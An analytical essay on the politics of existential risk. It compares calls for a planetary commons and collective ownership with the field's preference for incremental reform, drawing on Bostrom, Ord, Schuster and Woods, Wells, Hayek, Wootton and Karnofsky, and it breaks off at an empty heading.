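# Existential Risk and Radical Politics: Planetary Commons, Collectivism and the Preference for Reform

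## Existential risk, its governance, and the question of radical change

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's long-term potential. The standard examples are nuclear war, engineered pandemics and uncontrolled artificial intelligence. Many of the people who study these threats want stronger global rules and institutions. In *Endgame Philosophy*, the opening chapter of *Calamity Theory* (2021), Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods, both scholars of English, write that if the planet has to be governed as a whole, this seems to lead towards "a discussion of collectivism or planetary political commons". Yet they find that people who study existential risk "tend to look askance at any form of radical political change". They also complain that these people have little to say against capitalism or military budgets.

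They claim only that governance points towards a *discussion* of collectivism, which is much weaker than claiming that nobody could govern the planet without it. Their remark leaves open the harder question of whether governance does require collectivism. It also leaves open why researchers in the field hold back from radical change and what else people have proposed.

### What counts as an existential risk

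The term "existential risk" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) sorted dangers by how many people they affect (one person, a local group or all of humankind) and how severe they are (endurable or terminal). Existential risks are both global and terminal. In his words, the bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

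A catastrophe can be existential even if everyone survives. Bostrom classed a Nazi-style Reich lasting a decade as an endurable risk, horrible as it would be, because humanity could eventually recover. By the same reasoning, a world tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would be a terminal risk. A state of affairs that later generations cannot undo is usually called lock-in. It is a concern throughout the debate about governance, since an authority strong enough to prevent extinction might also be strong enough to make itself permanent.

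Bostrom's "potential" also covers much that most people would not think of as survival. One of his four types of existential disaster, the "crunch", is a future in which human life continues but never develops into a society of technologically enhanced beings. Cremer and Kemp (2024) object to this in *Democratising Risk*, arguing that the field's dominant approach measures existential risk by the loss of very large quantities of value, and judges value by utilitarian, transhumanist and longtermist assumptions that most people do not share. These assumptions are, roughly, that total welfare is what matters, that humanity should outgrow its biological limits, and that the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions.

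In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord gave a shorter but equally broad definition of an existential risk, as one that threatens the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He kept the word "catastrophe" for the destruction itself. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, also defines the catastrophe first, and then the risk as the chance of it. *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025), a review by two Cambridge researchers for the United Nations disaster-risk office and the International Science Council, instead defines existential risk by extinction or the irreversible collapse of society worldwide. That definition excludes a stagnant but comfortable humanity. It probably also excludes a stable tyranny, which would remove one of the main arguments against concentrating power to prevent extinction.

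Estimates of the probability of existential catastrophe are still guesswork. Ord put the chance of one in the next hundred years at about one in six. Bostrom had earlier written that any estimate below 25 per cent would be misguided, and called this his subjective opinion. Sundaram and Mani cite critics who say Ord's figures are also personal judgements, only loosely based on evidence.

Few people make these judgements. Scientists who had worked on the atomic bomb or worried about it gave the early warnings, philosophers named and defined the subject after 2000, and researchers from many other disciplines have since joined them. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute opened in 2005 and has since closed, and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk opened in 2011. The field developed alongside longtermism and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how money and effort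 can do the most good. Sundaram and Mani searched the Scopus database for "existential risk" and found 455 documents up to 2024. In their analysis of the literature, authors in the United States and Britain accounted for 64.8 per cent and authors in Africa for 1.1 per cent, and they found no institution in Asia or Africa that concentrates on these risks. They admit that bibliographic searches miss a lot in this field, because much of the work circulates on forums and in shared documents. Some of the funding is private. In an interview with The Good Robot, *Transhumanism and Existential Risk with Josh Schuster and Derek Woods*, Woods pointed to the millions that technology billionaires such as Elon Musk and Jaan Tallinn have contributed.

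### A benefit that nobody has reason enough to pay for

Bostrom called reducing existential risk a global public good, meaning that nobody can be excluded from the benefit and one person's enjoyment of it does not leave less for others. If somebody deflects an asteroid heading for Earth, everyone is protected, including those who paid nothing, and protecting one person does not make anyone else less safe.

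Goods of this kind tend to be undersupplied. Suppose a pandemic surveillance programme would cost $10 billion and be worth $100 billion to the world, spread evenly over its people. A country with 4 per cent of the world's population would gain $4 billion, so it would not fund the programme alone, because it would lose $6 billion overall. If the world consisted of 25 such countries and they split the cost equally, each would pay $0.4 billion for a benefit of $4 billion. But each would do better still if the other 24 paid and it did not. A firm is in a worse position than a state, since it cannot tax anyone or withhold the safety from people who refuse to buy it. Some firms also earn money from the dangerous technology itself, while the danger falls on everybody.

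The sums leave out the largest group of beneficiaries, people not yet born. Boyd and Wilson, whose work Sundaram and Mani draw on, argue that this group has the most to gain from humanity's survival. Its members can neither pay nor vote, which gives the field's concern with the far future practical importance. If the stakes are as large as Greaves suggests they may be, even a tiny reduction in the probability of catastrophe could be worth more than almost anything else governments fund, and they would be failing to fund it.

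Sharing the cost through a fund solves the problem of the surveillance programme, but it would not be enough for every hazard. Bostrom imagined most countries banning a destructive form of nanotechnology while a few less scrupulous ones continued to develop it. If the technology involved self-replicating machines, a single breach could be fatal. The other countries could try to pay the holdouts to comply, but a country that knows its agreement is essential can keep raising its price, and the bargain may fail even though everyone would be better off with it. Holdouts therefore call for something closer to enforcement.

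Global governance means the rules and institutions that bind or coordinate actors across the world, and it need not involve a government. The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, though no world state enforces it. A world government would be a single political authority over all states, able to enforce its laws. No such government exists, and current global governance has been built up one hazard at a time. In a mapping of these arrangements reported by Sundaram and Mani, Kemp and Rhodes found that international law covers several of the hazards but usually inadequately, often because the institutions have no clear means of enforcement. International rules also do less about the weaknesses, such as those in food supply, that turn a local disaster into a global one.

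### Commons, collectivism and an undefined phrase

Public goods are easily confused with commons, which makes common ownership seem to follow from the economics. A public good is a kind of benefit, while a commons is an arrangement in which users hold and govern something jointly, through rules they share in making. The graziers of a village pasture, for example, may agree how many animals each can put on it. Either can exist without the other. NASA's programme for tracking near-Earth asteroids, which Bostrom mentions, belongs to one government but provides a public good to the whole world. A pasture held in common is not a public good, because the grass one cow eats is no longer available to the others.

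Collectivism goes further than treating a single resource as a commons. In this debate, it means common ownership or control of the main productive and dangerous technologies, in place of private or national control. It would cover laboratories that can build a pathogen, as well as factories and data centres.

"Planetary political commons" is harder to define. Schuster and Woods do not define it in the chapter where they use it. They also use "planetary commons" there once, again without a definition, when they describe each embodied person as "embedded" in it. Their third chapter, *The Existential Roots of Existential Risk*, does not define the term either, but it offers better clues. There they want collective decision-making, consent and hospitality "at a planetary level", and say that this "may be a kind of planetary government" whose form people have still to invent. They also call for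 a "radical sharing" of the planet, including its burdens and benefits, and insist that no single idea or way of existence can own the Earth. Schuster's remarks to The Good Robot also lean towards consultation, consent and participation.

A workable definition that fits these passages is shared political rule by the world's people over what their survival depends on. The weight falls on *rule*. On this reading the world's people could jointly decide what a privately owned laboratory may do, and a planetary political commons would exist without collectivism. The "or" in the original sentence would then separate two different things, where a quick reader might take it to join two names for one. (Earth-system lawyers use "planetary commons" in another sense again, for the biophysical systems that keep the planet stable.)

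### Two scales that the debate runs together

Separating the question of how centralised authority is from the question of how far ownership is shared clears up much of the confusion. The authority scale runs from decisions made by many independent states or smaller bodies to what Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. The ownership scale runs from private and national property to common ownership by everyone. The main proposals for governing humanity under existential risk fall into five groups, which occupy quite different positions on these scales.

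| Position | How centralised is authority? | How far is ownership shared? |
|---|---|---|
| Planetary commons and common ownership | Planetary in reach, form left open | Very far |
| Reform within existing institutions | Little; states stay sovereign | Little; private and national property stay |
| A world authority | Very, at least over dangerous technologies | Left open; private property can stay |
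| Commons governed at many levels | Little; many centres, none in command | Partly; users hold particular things jointly |
| Democratic control and levelling of power | Usually little; citizens gain a say over elites | Left open |

These placements are rough, and people within each camp disagree. As the last row shows, neither of the table's scales measures democracy. A world parliament with universal suffrage and a world dictatorship could be equally centralised, and a politburo can administer common property without consulting its supposed owners. Cremer and Kemp call the dominant approach undemocratic and aligned with the interests of elites who themselves add to the risk. Their complaint is about who gets to decide, starting with who decides what counts as a catastrophe.

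Incremental reform leaves sovereign states, private property and existing institutions in place. An example is a better-funded inspectorate for the weapons convention. Radical political change alters who holds sovereignty, property or power, though a proposal may alter only one of these.

Bostrom's 2002 paper is the clearest case. He supposes that a leading laboratory has built an assembler, a machine that can build a wide range of objects atom by atom. Designs for destructive replicators are already on the internet, no reliable defence exists, and other laboratories are close behind. He hopes most nations would accept strict monitoring and temporary limits on what assemblers may do. The rest would face pressure and, if that failed, "force or the threat of force". He argues that in such an extreme case the need to prevent humanity's destruction overrides the normal prohibition on violating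 sovereignty, and that a state commits an act of aggression merely by deciding to go ahead without adequate regulation. He would allow a powerful nation to act alone, but in the longer run he favours an integrated international security system in place of national strength.

Few proposals would change sovereignty more radically than that one, but it does not address property. The scenario does not specify who owns the laboratory. Bostrom thinks it is probably impossible to stop the development of a technology with large commercial potential, and he would rather influence the order in which technologies arrive than change who profits from them. The opposite combination is just as coherent. A country could transfer its biotechnology firms to the joint ownership of its citizens while keeping its army, its borders and its right to refuse any treaty. This would change property a great deal without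 changing how the world is governed.

The charge that researchers in the field shy away from radical political change is therefore too broad. Schuster and Woods themselves describe Bostrom's readiness for preventive action as potentially militaristic, and in *The Existential Roots of Existential Risk* they object that several thinkers in the field, including Bostrom, have entertained pervasive surveillance, perhaps under a benevolent authoritarian government. This evidence suggests that these thinkers are willing to consider drastic uses of political power but are cautious about changes to property.

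## The case for a planetary commons and common ownership

Schuster and Woods think that leaving property as it is leaves one of the main sources of existential risk in place. In *Endgame Philosophy* they describe capitalism as an economy that demands growth and resources indefinitely, and they infer that it must eventually produce an existential crisis. They give this argument only a few lines. They do not estimate when growth would reach its limit, or consider economists' usual reply that an economy can grow in value while using less material and energy.

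Schuster and Woods's other argument against capitalism does not depend on a limit to growth. They quote the literary scholar Molly Wallace, who describes how nations and corporations exploit gaps between countries' regulations, a practice she calls the "outsourcing of risk". For example, if containment would cost a chemical firm $50 million in one country and $5 million in another with laxer rules, the firm would save $45 million by moving. The people living near the new plant would bear the danger and face a long struggle for redress. Schuster and Woods conclude that curbing such recklessness "would have to involve transitioning out of capitalism". A sceptic will say that curbing it requires the same safety rules in both countries, whoever owns the plant.

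Schuster and Woods also complain that existential risk researchers support nuclear disarmament but do not campaign to cut the military budgets that pay for the weapons. They say that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, is a major funder of work towards superintelligence. If so, military budgets fund two of the dangers that worry the field most.

Schuster and Woods also object that the field treats "humanity" as a single victim. Bostrom's threshold leaves out the destruction of a particular people. The Potawatomi scholar Kyle Powys Whyte points out that colonialism has already put Indigenous peoples through much of what others now dread from climate change, including ecosystem collapse and forced relocation. The geographer Kathryn Yusoff adds that resource extraction still follows colonial patterns, and Schuster and Woods expect the minerals for any world-saving technology to come largely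 from Black and Brown communities. Bostrom could reply that calling a genocide "endurable" for the species classifies it without judging its importance, and Schuster and Woods accept that he does not deny past suffering. But the classification influences which dangers get attention, and the people who make it are mostly secure themselves. That gives the people most exposed to these dangers a claim to a say in how they are classified.

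Other critics of longtermism have reached similar conclusions through different arguments. Crary (2023) accepts the common charge that longtermists flatter their rich donors and ask little about where the money came from, but considers it badly incomplete. She thinks an uncritical attitude to existing political and economic institutions is part of longtermism's basic philosophy, so it would presumably survive a change of donors. *Radical longtermism and the seduction of endless growth*, a review of a book by the longtermist philosopher William MacAskill, traces the problem to the utilitarian idea that the right response to anything valuable is to maximise it. The review likens this idea to the consumer society's belief that bigger is better.

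### Radical sharing and its limits

In *The Existential Roots of Existential Risk*, Schuster and Woods call for "radical sharing", which they expect to come about by persuasion. They suggest that the only way to truly reduce existential risks may be "to convince everyone to share the planet". They prefer new forms of democracy to altering people, such as by the biological improvement of moral behaviour that the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu propose. They also distinguish making a technology widely available from making it democratically. A company could give everyone on Earth access to a superintelligent machine that nobody outside the company helped design.

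They leave out almost everything a constitution would have to settle. They do not say whether sharing the planet means owning its laboratories and mines jointly or only having a vote on how their owners use them. They also do not say who would vote, at what level, or what would happen to a country that refused to share. Persuading everyone is a demanding condition when one group with a pathogen could cause a catastrophe. They could answer that no alternative meets the condition either, and they do say it is hard to imagine any mix of surveillance and benevolent authoritarianism that would stop every malicious agent.

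Schuster and Woods acknowledge that their own politics offers no guarantee. *Endgame Philosophy* contains a warning that extreme violence has no permanent, fail-safe solution, political or technological. They draw on Hannah Arendt, the political theorist of totalitarianism, who thought that people will always be a danger to one another and can only reduce that danger by building durable public institutions and long-term public goods. Schuster and Woods go further and trace genocidal thinking to attempts to settle the human condition once and for all. The same objection would apply to a planetary commons designed to end existential risk permanently.

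Schuster and Woods are also cautious about communism. Ray Brassier, a philosopher with Marxist commitments, defends what he calls a left-wing Prometheanism, in which people would use reason and technology to remake the human condition for the sake of justice and an end to scarcity. Schuster and Woods find the aim genuine but worry that the technologies could escape any collective's control or produce changes that no later collective could reverse. They also doubt that a collective would necessarily use such powers reasonably, and cite the way most humans treat other animals. They therefore do not believe that common ownership makes a dangerous technology safe. They draw instead on Hans Jonas, a philosopher of technology and responsibility, whose argument they read as ruling out permanent existential decisions made on behalf of future generations. This objection to lock-in would apply equally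 to a world commune and a world tyrant.

### The argument in steps

Schuster and Woods write as critics and never set their case out formally. A stricter version, with the gaps filled in, would run as follows:

1. Some threats to human survival cross every border, so no state can protect its people alone.
2. Protection therefore requires governance of the planet as a whole.
3. Production for profit and military competition between states create many of these threats, and shift much of the harm on to people with little say.
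4. Rules that leave property and military power where they are cannot remove the threats at their source.
5. An authority that ruled from above, without the consent of the people it ruled, would be an existential danger of its own.
6. So the world's people must share in ruling over what their survival depends on.
7. Shared rule will fail as long as private owners or single states control the main productive and dangerous technologies.
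8. So the world's people must own or control those technologies in common.

Somebody could accept statement 6, the planetary political commons, without accepting statement 8, collectivism. Statement 7 links the two by moving from shared rule to shared property. Schuster and Woods defend the claims about capitalism and unaccountable power at some length, but they offer much less support for statement 7, so readers have to look to other writers for that.

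The book has received modest attention, mostly from scholars of literature and theory. Bould (2023), in *Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods, Calamity theory*, a review for the journal *American Literary History*, begins by listing ecological disasters and complaining that governments spend far more on borders and armies than on averting climate change, a concern similar to the book's. Bostrom and other leading figures in the field seem not to have published a reply. Differences in training may partly explain this. Hecker, in *Existential Risk and the Technological Understanding of Being*, a doctoral thesis at Cambridge, observes that existential risk research draws on many disciplines but gives no prominent role to history or political theory.

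### Wells and the collectivised world

The claim that a safe world must also be a socialist one is much older than the field. The novelist H. G. Wells defended it at the start of the Second World War in four monthly articles for the *Fortnightly Review*, which he published as a book in January 1940. According to *H. G. Wells, World War II and the New World Order*, the first *Times Literary Supplement* of that year gave the book a full-page review and made it the main subject of its leading article, and T. S. Eliot wrote about one of the instalments to distinguish his own hopes for the world from Wells's.

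In *The New World Order*, Wells (1940) summarized what he had learned about war and peace, beginning with the "disruptive forces" that had made the old system of states unworkable. Modern transport had abolished distance, and modern machinery had given governments far more destructive power than a politically divided world could safely contain. The same changes had left many young people without work or purpose, and Wells regarded them as ready recruits for violence.

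Wells called the next chapter "Socialism Unavoidable". The war was already driving governments to take control of industry, even those that disliked socialism, and he expected this to continue. The open question was whether each state would collectivise its own economy to fight the others or they would all do it together. The following chapter is about federation, then a fashionable idea. The American journalist Clarence Streit had just proposed a union of fifteen democracies, but Wells doubted that countries could pool their sovereignty while keeping rival economies. They would go on competing for markets and raw materials, and their quarrels would break up the union.

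Wells gave an argument for the missing statement 7. He thought that private and national control of the economy would defeat any shared political rule, because the people who held it would keep giving states reasons to fight. *The New World Order (Wells book)*, an encyclopedia article, quotes him defining the alternative as the handling of mankind's common affairs "by a common control responsible to the whole community". He wanted a revolution with three parts: "outright world-socialism, scientifically planned and directed", a strong insistence on law and individual rights, and the fullest freedom of speech and criticism. He added the rights because he feared what planners might do without them.

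Wells was less clear about how the revolution would happen. The Spectator (1940) found the ten-article Declaration of the Rights of Man, which all participating countries were to accept, comprehensive and highly interesting, but noted that Wells wavered about timing. In one place he wrote that the new order would arrive gradually, "step by step and here and there", and in another that the whole system of nationalist individualism had to go. These are quite different plans. A gradual change would mean a long period in which some countries had collectivised and others had not, which on Wells's own account would be dangerous.

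### Hayek's federation and Wootton's reply

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued nearly the opposite in an essay of September 1939, four months before Wells's book appeared. Like Wells, he wanted states to give up much of their sovereignty for the sake of peace, but he thought a federation could last only if it did very little economic planning.

Hayek started from a point that Wells would have accepted, that a political union needs an economic one. Cafe Hayek's *Bonus Quotation of the Day* (2021) reproduces his explanation that a state that closes its economy creates "a solidarity of interests among all its inhabitants" and sets those interests against the inhabitants of other states. If a country shuts out foreign steel, its steelworkers, mill owners and mining towns share a stake in keeping the barrier, and foreign steelmakers have a stake in breaking it, so a commercial disagreement becomes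 a national one. If steel crosses the border freely, a fall in its price hurts steelmakers in both countries and helps carmakers in both. People who are opponents on steel may be allies on wheat, and countries no longer face one another as blocs.

Hayek's *The Economic Conditions of Interstate Federalism* (reprinted by FEE in 2017) begins with the benefits of free movement. People, goods and capital could go anywhere in the union, under common rules of law and with one currency. Hayek warned, though, that economic union would put "very definite limitations" on some widely cherished ambitions, chiefly planning. Once borders are open, a member state cannot keep the prices of its products above those in neighbouring states, because customers will buy there instead. If it taxes capital heavily, capital will leave. Even a limit on working hours is hard for one member to maintain if its neighbours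 do not follow.

Hayek thought that a federation could not simply take over the powers its members had lost. According to the summary of *Economic Conditions of Inter-State Federalism*, central direction of an economy has preconditions, and for Hayek the main one was agreement about values. Somebody has to decide whose industry to protect and who will pay for it. Inside a nation, people may accept such sacrifices because they feel they belong together. Hayek did not expect a French peasant to willingly pay more for fertiliser to help the British chemical industry, and he concluded that a federation would have to force its plans on people or give them up. Neither the members nor the federation would then do much planning, and there would be less government in total.

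He returned to the subject in chapter 15 of *The Road to Serfdom* (1944). In the extract published by Federal Union, he described federation as the transfer of "certain strictly defined powers" to an international authority, while countries remain responsible for their internal affairs. He considered it the only form of association that could produce international order without straining countries' legitimate wish for independence, but he scorned the more extravagant plans to federate the whole world. The authority's powers would be mainly negative, in that it would need to be able to forbid states to harm their neighbours but would not tell them what to produce.

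Barbara Wootton, a British economist and social scientist, belonged to Federal Union, which campaigned for these ideas in Britain. She wanted a world federation built on equality, popular democracy and social welfare, and developed her version partly in reaction to Hayek and other economists in the organisation. In her pamphlet *Socialism and Federation* (1941), she argued that the two were compatible. A federation settles which matters governments decide together, and its voters can then choose a socialist programme or a liberal one. Writing free markets into the constitution as a condition of peace would take that choice away.

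Wootton's *Freedom under Planning* (1945) answers Hayek's claim about values. People can plan together without agreeing on everything, as long as they agree enough on a few practical aims, such as full employment or adequate housing. Democracies regularly reach that sort of agreement. Hayek's French peasant is asked to subsidise a foreign industry without being given a reason. He might respond differently if the British chemical workers were also paying towards his pension. Wootton thought political arrangements could build solidarity over time, whereas Hayek mostly treated solidarity as a fixed limit on what those arrangements could do.

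European integration has since provided a partial test, and each of them can find some support in it. In the mid-1980s the European Community spent around two thirds of its budget on agriculture, so German taxpayers supported French farmers for years without the union collapsing. But the whole budget was only about 1 per cent of the members' national income, and it has stayed near that level. Europeans have agreed to some planning across borders, but far less than a socialist federation would need. These countries are also neighbours and fairly rich, so a planetary scheme would face a harder test.

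The two sides were arguing about war between states, the main danger at the time. Hayek's negative authority could already do much against a danger such as an engineered pathogen, because it could forbid dangerous experiments whoever owned the laboratory. Wells would have said that owners and governments who stood to gain would keep trying to evade the prohibition.

### Who would own, and who would decide

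The revival of these ideas since about 2000 owes more to ecology and the failures of Soviet planning than to fear of extinction. Michael Hardt and Antonio Negri, in *Commonwealth* (2009) and *Assembly* (2017), and Pierre Dardot and Christian Laval, in *Common* (2014), tried to describe shared wealth that belongs neither to private owners nor to the state. The Japanese Marx scholar Kohei Saito brought a similar idea to a mass readership with his case for degrowth communism, which has sold more than half a million copies in Japan and was published in English as *Slow Down* (2024). In *Corona, Climate, Chronic Emergency* (2020), Andreas Malm, a Swedish historian of fossil fuels, wants the existing state to take charge. In *Climate Leviathan* (2018), the geographers Geoff Mann and Joel Wainwright want an anti-capitalist politics without a planetary sovereign, which they call Climate X.

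| Proposal | Who would own? | Who would decide? |
|---|---|---|
| Hardt and Negri | Nobody; access is equal and open | The many people who produce shared wealth, democratically |
| Dardot and Laval | Nobody; users have rights of use | Those who take part in an activity, joined in federations |
| Saito | Workers and citizens jointly | Co-operatives, municipalities and citizens' assemblies |
| Malm | The state, at least for fossil fuel companies | Governments under pressure from mass movements |
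| Mann and Wainwright | Left open, but not capital | Communities and movements in solidarity, with no world sovereign |

Hardt and Negri define the common most broadly, including air, water and soil, but also languages, scientific knowledge, computer code and anything else people produce by co-operating. They describe it as a way of organising wealth without any property. In their view, people already produce much of this wealth together and capital then takes a share, so a democracy of producers would free something that already exists. Dardot and Laval think this underestimates the difficulty. They deny that anything is common by nature or that capitalism will produce the common by itself. They argue that people have to institute it. Those who take part in an activity acquire obligations to one another, and with these the right to make its rules.

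The disagreement matters in practice for the hazards in this debate, although none of the four wrote mainly about them. Scientific knowledge is one of Hardt and Negri's central examples of the common, but equal, open access to the genetic sequence of a virus that could kill a tenth of the world's population would risk catastrophe. Dardot and Laval's version works better here, because a commons with rules can restrict what its members do. But the participants make those rules, so the virologists in a laboratory would decide how to handle a danger to everyone else. A planetary version would therefore have to count exposure to a danger as a kind of participation.

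Saito would instead do without some of these dangerous technologies, even under common ownership. He borrows from the French thinker André Gorz a distinction between open technologies, which communities can understand and manage, and technologies that lock people into dependence on experts and central control. His main example of the second kind is nuclear power, which needs secrecy and tight security whoever owns the plant, so common ownership would not make it democratic. He is also the most explicit of these writers about growth. He does not believe that rich economies can cut their use of energy and materials fast enough while they keep growing, and he proposes production for use instead of profit, shorter working hours, and worker control of workplaces.

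Malm objects that plans of this kind take too long. Emissions have to fall within years, no network of co-operatives is ready to replace the oil companies, and no workers' state is about to appear. That leaves the capitalist state, which he thinks cannot act against fossil capital unless popular movements force it to. He wants governments to nationalise the fossil fuel companies and convert them into public utilities that remove carbon dioxide from the air. He also wants strict controls on the trade in wild animals and on imports that drive deforestation, because both bring people into contact with new viruses. Of the recent collectivist proposals, his is closest to the field's subject matter, since he treats pandemics and climate change as products of the same economy. His model is the emergency planning of the early Soviet government. He acknowledges how badly that ended and that a permanent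 emergency state is a real danger, but argues that the alternative is worse.

Saito and Malm therefore disagree about the state more than about property. Mann and Wainwright's four possible futures help place that disagreement. They differ in whether they are capitalist and whether they have a planetary sovereign, which could declare an emergency and decide who must sacrifice what. Climate Leviathan, which Mann and Wainwright think is the most likely, is capitalist and has a sovereign. Climate Mao has a sovereign but is not capitalist. Climate Behemoth is capitalist and nationalist, and rejects any authority above the state. Climate X rejects both capitalism and the sovereign, and its principles are equality, the dignity of all, and solidarity among many different ways of living.

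In proposing Climate X, Mann and Wainwright accept most of the case against capitalism but rule out the "kind of planetary government" that Schuster and Woods leave open, at least if it would have final authority. Their reason is close to statement 5 in the argument above. They think a power that can save the planet by deciding who bears the burden will probably place it on the people who already bear the most, and they see no reason to expect a socialist sovereign to stay accountable either. But Climate X has no evident means of dealing with a community that keeps burning coal or keeps its weapons, and they admit that they cannot describe the proposal in any detail. That vagueness may be tolerable for climate change, where partial success still helps, but it is harder to accept for a hazard that a single defector could release.

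### The left's own objection

Some of the sharpest critics of using catastrophe to argue for radical change want that change themselves. Sasha Lilley, David McNally, Eddie Yuen and James Davis made this criticism in their 2012 essay collection, *Catastrophism*. They accept that ecological and social crises are real. But they reject the belief that disaster will itself deliver a better world or automatically make people act, according to a sympathetic review on a radical blog, also titled *Catastrophism* (GR, 2012).

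Lilley finds two versions of that belief on the left. In one, capitalism will collapse under its own contradictions. This encourages quietism, because people see little reason to take risks against a system they expect to fall. In the other, things must get worse before they can get better, and a determined few can hurry the process along. This leads to what she calls adventurism, and she counts the Weather Underground in the United States and the Red Army Faction in West Germany among its failures. But Lilley notes that labour militancy has often coincided with economic expansion and rising expectations, and concludes that neither booms nor slumps reliably produce radical movements.

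Yuen reaches a similar conclusion about environmental campaigns. He cites studies in which Americans who knew more about global warming felt less obliged to act. He partly blames the paralysing effect of fear and the habit of following a terrifying analysis with a trivial remedy. Davis adds that the right gains more from fear than the left. Frightened people tend to ask for order and protection, and a government can respond by strengthening its police and borders. Alarm about extinction might therefore create support for the surveillance that Schuster and Woods oppose as easily as it might for a planetary commons.

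GR accepts most of this but thinks the contributors dismiss the two old assumptions too quickly. Awareness may not be enough to produce action, but it is a better strategy than ignorance. If a catastrophe is already under way, radicals have to look for openings within it, though it would be foolish to welcome it. GR also returns to the question of growth. Capitalism has repeatedly used crises to renew itself. Whether the biosphere will eventually prevent this is arguable and can be settled only in retrospect, so people have to act on their best estimate of the probabilities.

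This is a warning about how to campaign for a commons. It does not refute the numbered argument, which does not claim that catastrophe will bring a commons about. Yuen wants movements to appeal to community and solidarity instead of austerity and discipline, and finds the beginnings of an alternative in urban farms, sustainability projects and the campaign for climate justice. People in these efforts already practise something like the sharing that Schuster and Woods recommend, though they are far from having any influence over weapons laboratories.

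## The case for reform within existing institutions

Researchers who favour reform begin with diplomats, health officials, legislators, company directors and others who already have some influence over weapons laboratories. They ask these people for modest changes, such as a better emergency plan or a new office inside an existing organisation. Reformers have given reasons for this modesty, though critics often attribute it to timidity or self-interest. Someone who shared all of Schuster and Woods's objections to capitalism could still accept several of those reasons.

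### The stated reasons

Reformers tend to ask what the next million dollars or the next year of work would achieve, rather than what the best possible world would look like. This method is clearest in the Global Priorities Project's *Existential Risk* (2017), a report that six researchers wrote with funding from the Finnish foreign ministry, available on the website of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They looked for strategies likely to offer "the largest reduction in risk for a given cost", counting time and political will as costs along with money.

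Suppose the risk from engineered pathogens is 10 per cent over a century. A world constitution would halve it, but a campaign for one has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. A proper inspectorate would cut the risk only to 9.9 per cent, but the same effort has a 1 in 5 chance of securing one. The expected gain is 0.0005 percentage points from the first campaign and 0.02 from the second, forty times as much. If the constitution's chance were 1 in 100, however, its expected gain would be 0.05 points, more than the inspectorate's. Comparing expected gains therefore supports reform only if radical change is very unlikely to succeed, and nobody has measured how likely it is.

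The researchers gathered 107 ideas from experts and from one another. They scored each on its difficulty, its benefits and the effort already going into it, then narrowed the list to 17, then six, then three. They excluded ideas "too general to imply a clear course of action", which would probably have ruled out most calls for a planetary commons. They also considered making it a crime against humanity to recklessly risk human extinction, but did not recommend this because it would require amending the International Criminal Court's founding treaty, which key states have never ratified.

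Large political changes may also cause unforeseen harm. The Global Priorities Project recommends caution partly because political processes "confound even experienced forecasters". Even one of its own proposals, a government commissioner for future generations, could lead other ministries to stop thinking about the future because somebody else now has that job. If one small office could backfire, it is hard to see how anyone could know whether abolishing private property would make a pandemic more or less likely. People can at least notice a small mistake and undo it. This is a good argument when errors give some warning, but it is weaker for hazards whose first serious accident might be irreversible. Leaving present institutions alone is also a choice with uncertain effects.

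Uncertainty about values also favors reform over revolution. Bostrom argued in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) that people may be badly confused about what ultimately matters, so they should preserve their ability to find out and change course. In *The Precipice*, Ord imagines a "Long Reflection", a period after the immediate dangers have passed in which humanity could think about what kind of future it wants before doing anything irreversible. On this view, a revolution that installed one theory of justice worldwide would come too early, however attractive the theory.

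Ord also thinks survival belongs to neither the left nor the right, and warns that attaching it to one side of a political divide would be a disaster. Communist, conservative and liberal governments would all have to sign an effective treaty on pathogens, and a campaign that made the end of capitalism a condition would lose most of them before talks began. The Global Priorities Project points to the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, in force since 1989, which nearly every state has ratified although no central body enforces it. However, terms that every government will accept often require little of them.

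Another argument for reform is that new institutions take time to build. If a dangerous technology is five years away, a new world order that takes fifty years to build will not help. Even a ban on blinding laser weapons, a comparatively modest addition to humanitarian law, came into force 12 years after a state first raised it. Bostrom relies heavily on this argument in his recent work on AI. But it also counts against slow reforms and in favour of anything that people can do quickly, such as a government seizing a laboratory, which it could do in an afternoon.

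### Karnofsky's ship

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of Open Philanthropy, one of the largest funders of work on existential risk, has explained more fully than most where he thinks radical change fits among ways to improve the world. His 2021 Cold Takes post, *Rowing, Steering, Anchoring, Equity, Mutiny*, compares the world to a ship and groups people by how they try to improve it. Rowers try to speed the ship up through science, technology and economic growth. Steerers look for obstacles ahead, such as climate change or advanced AI, and try to change course. Those who anchor want to keep things as they are or return to how they were a generation ago. Others work for equity, meaning fairer relations among the passengers. Mutineers object to the people in charge and to the whole purpose of the voyage.

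Karnofsky says that any of these could be the right priority, depending on where the ship is going and who decides. He puts longtermists among the steerers. He thinks equity has a very good record, citing civil rights movements and social safety nets, and he gives growth much of the credit for two centuries of rising living standards. He feels he understands mutiny least. People who demand "systemic change", he notes, sometimes mean abolishing private property, sometimes much more redistribution, and sometimes little beyond an angry tone. He sympathises with the last two but is sceptical of the first, because he has heard few specific proposals for a replacement apart from socialist ones that he does not support, and because the existing order seems to him to have produced astonishing progress.

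He also quotes Rob Wiblin, a writer and interviewer in the effective altruism movement, who thinks "sudden dramatic changes in society usually lead to worse outcomes than gradual evolutionary improvements". Wiblin would happily tinker with governments and markets, but would rarely replace them entirely.

Karnofsky is less strict with steering than with mutiny. He admits that steering has an unimpressive record, that historical communism was one of its failures, and that he knows of hardly any case in which people anticipated and changed a development more than 10 or 20 years away. He supports it anyway, because he thinks the important events of this century are easier to foresee than those of earlier ones. A mutineer could ask for the same allowance, since present-day socialists also know things that Lenin did not and would not have to repeat Soviet planning.

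His evidence of progress also concerns welfare more than survival. Life expectancy and incomes rose over the same two centuries in which people invented nuclear weapons and learned to alter viruses, and Karnofsky himself lists rising catastrophic risk among the possible harms of rowing. He would answer that this is why he favours steering, but then he and the mutineers disagree about whether existing institutions can steer.

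### Plans, offices and assemblies

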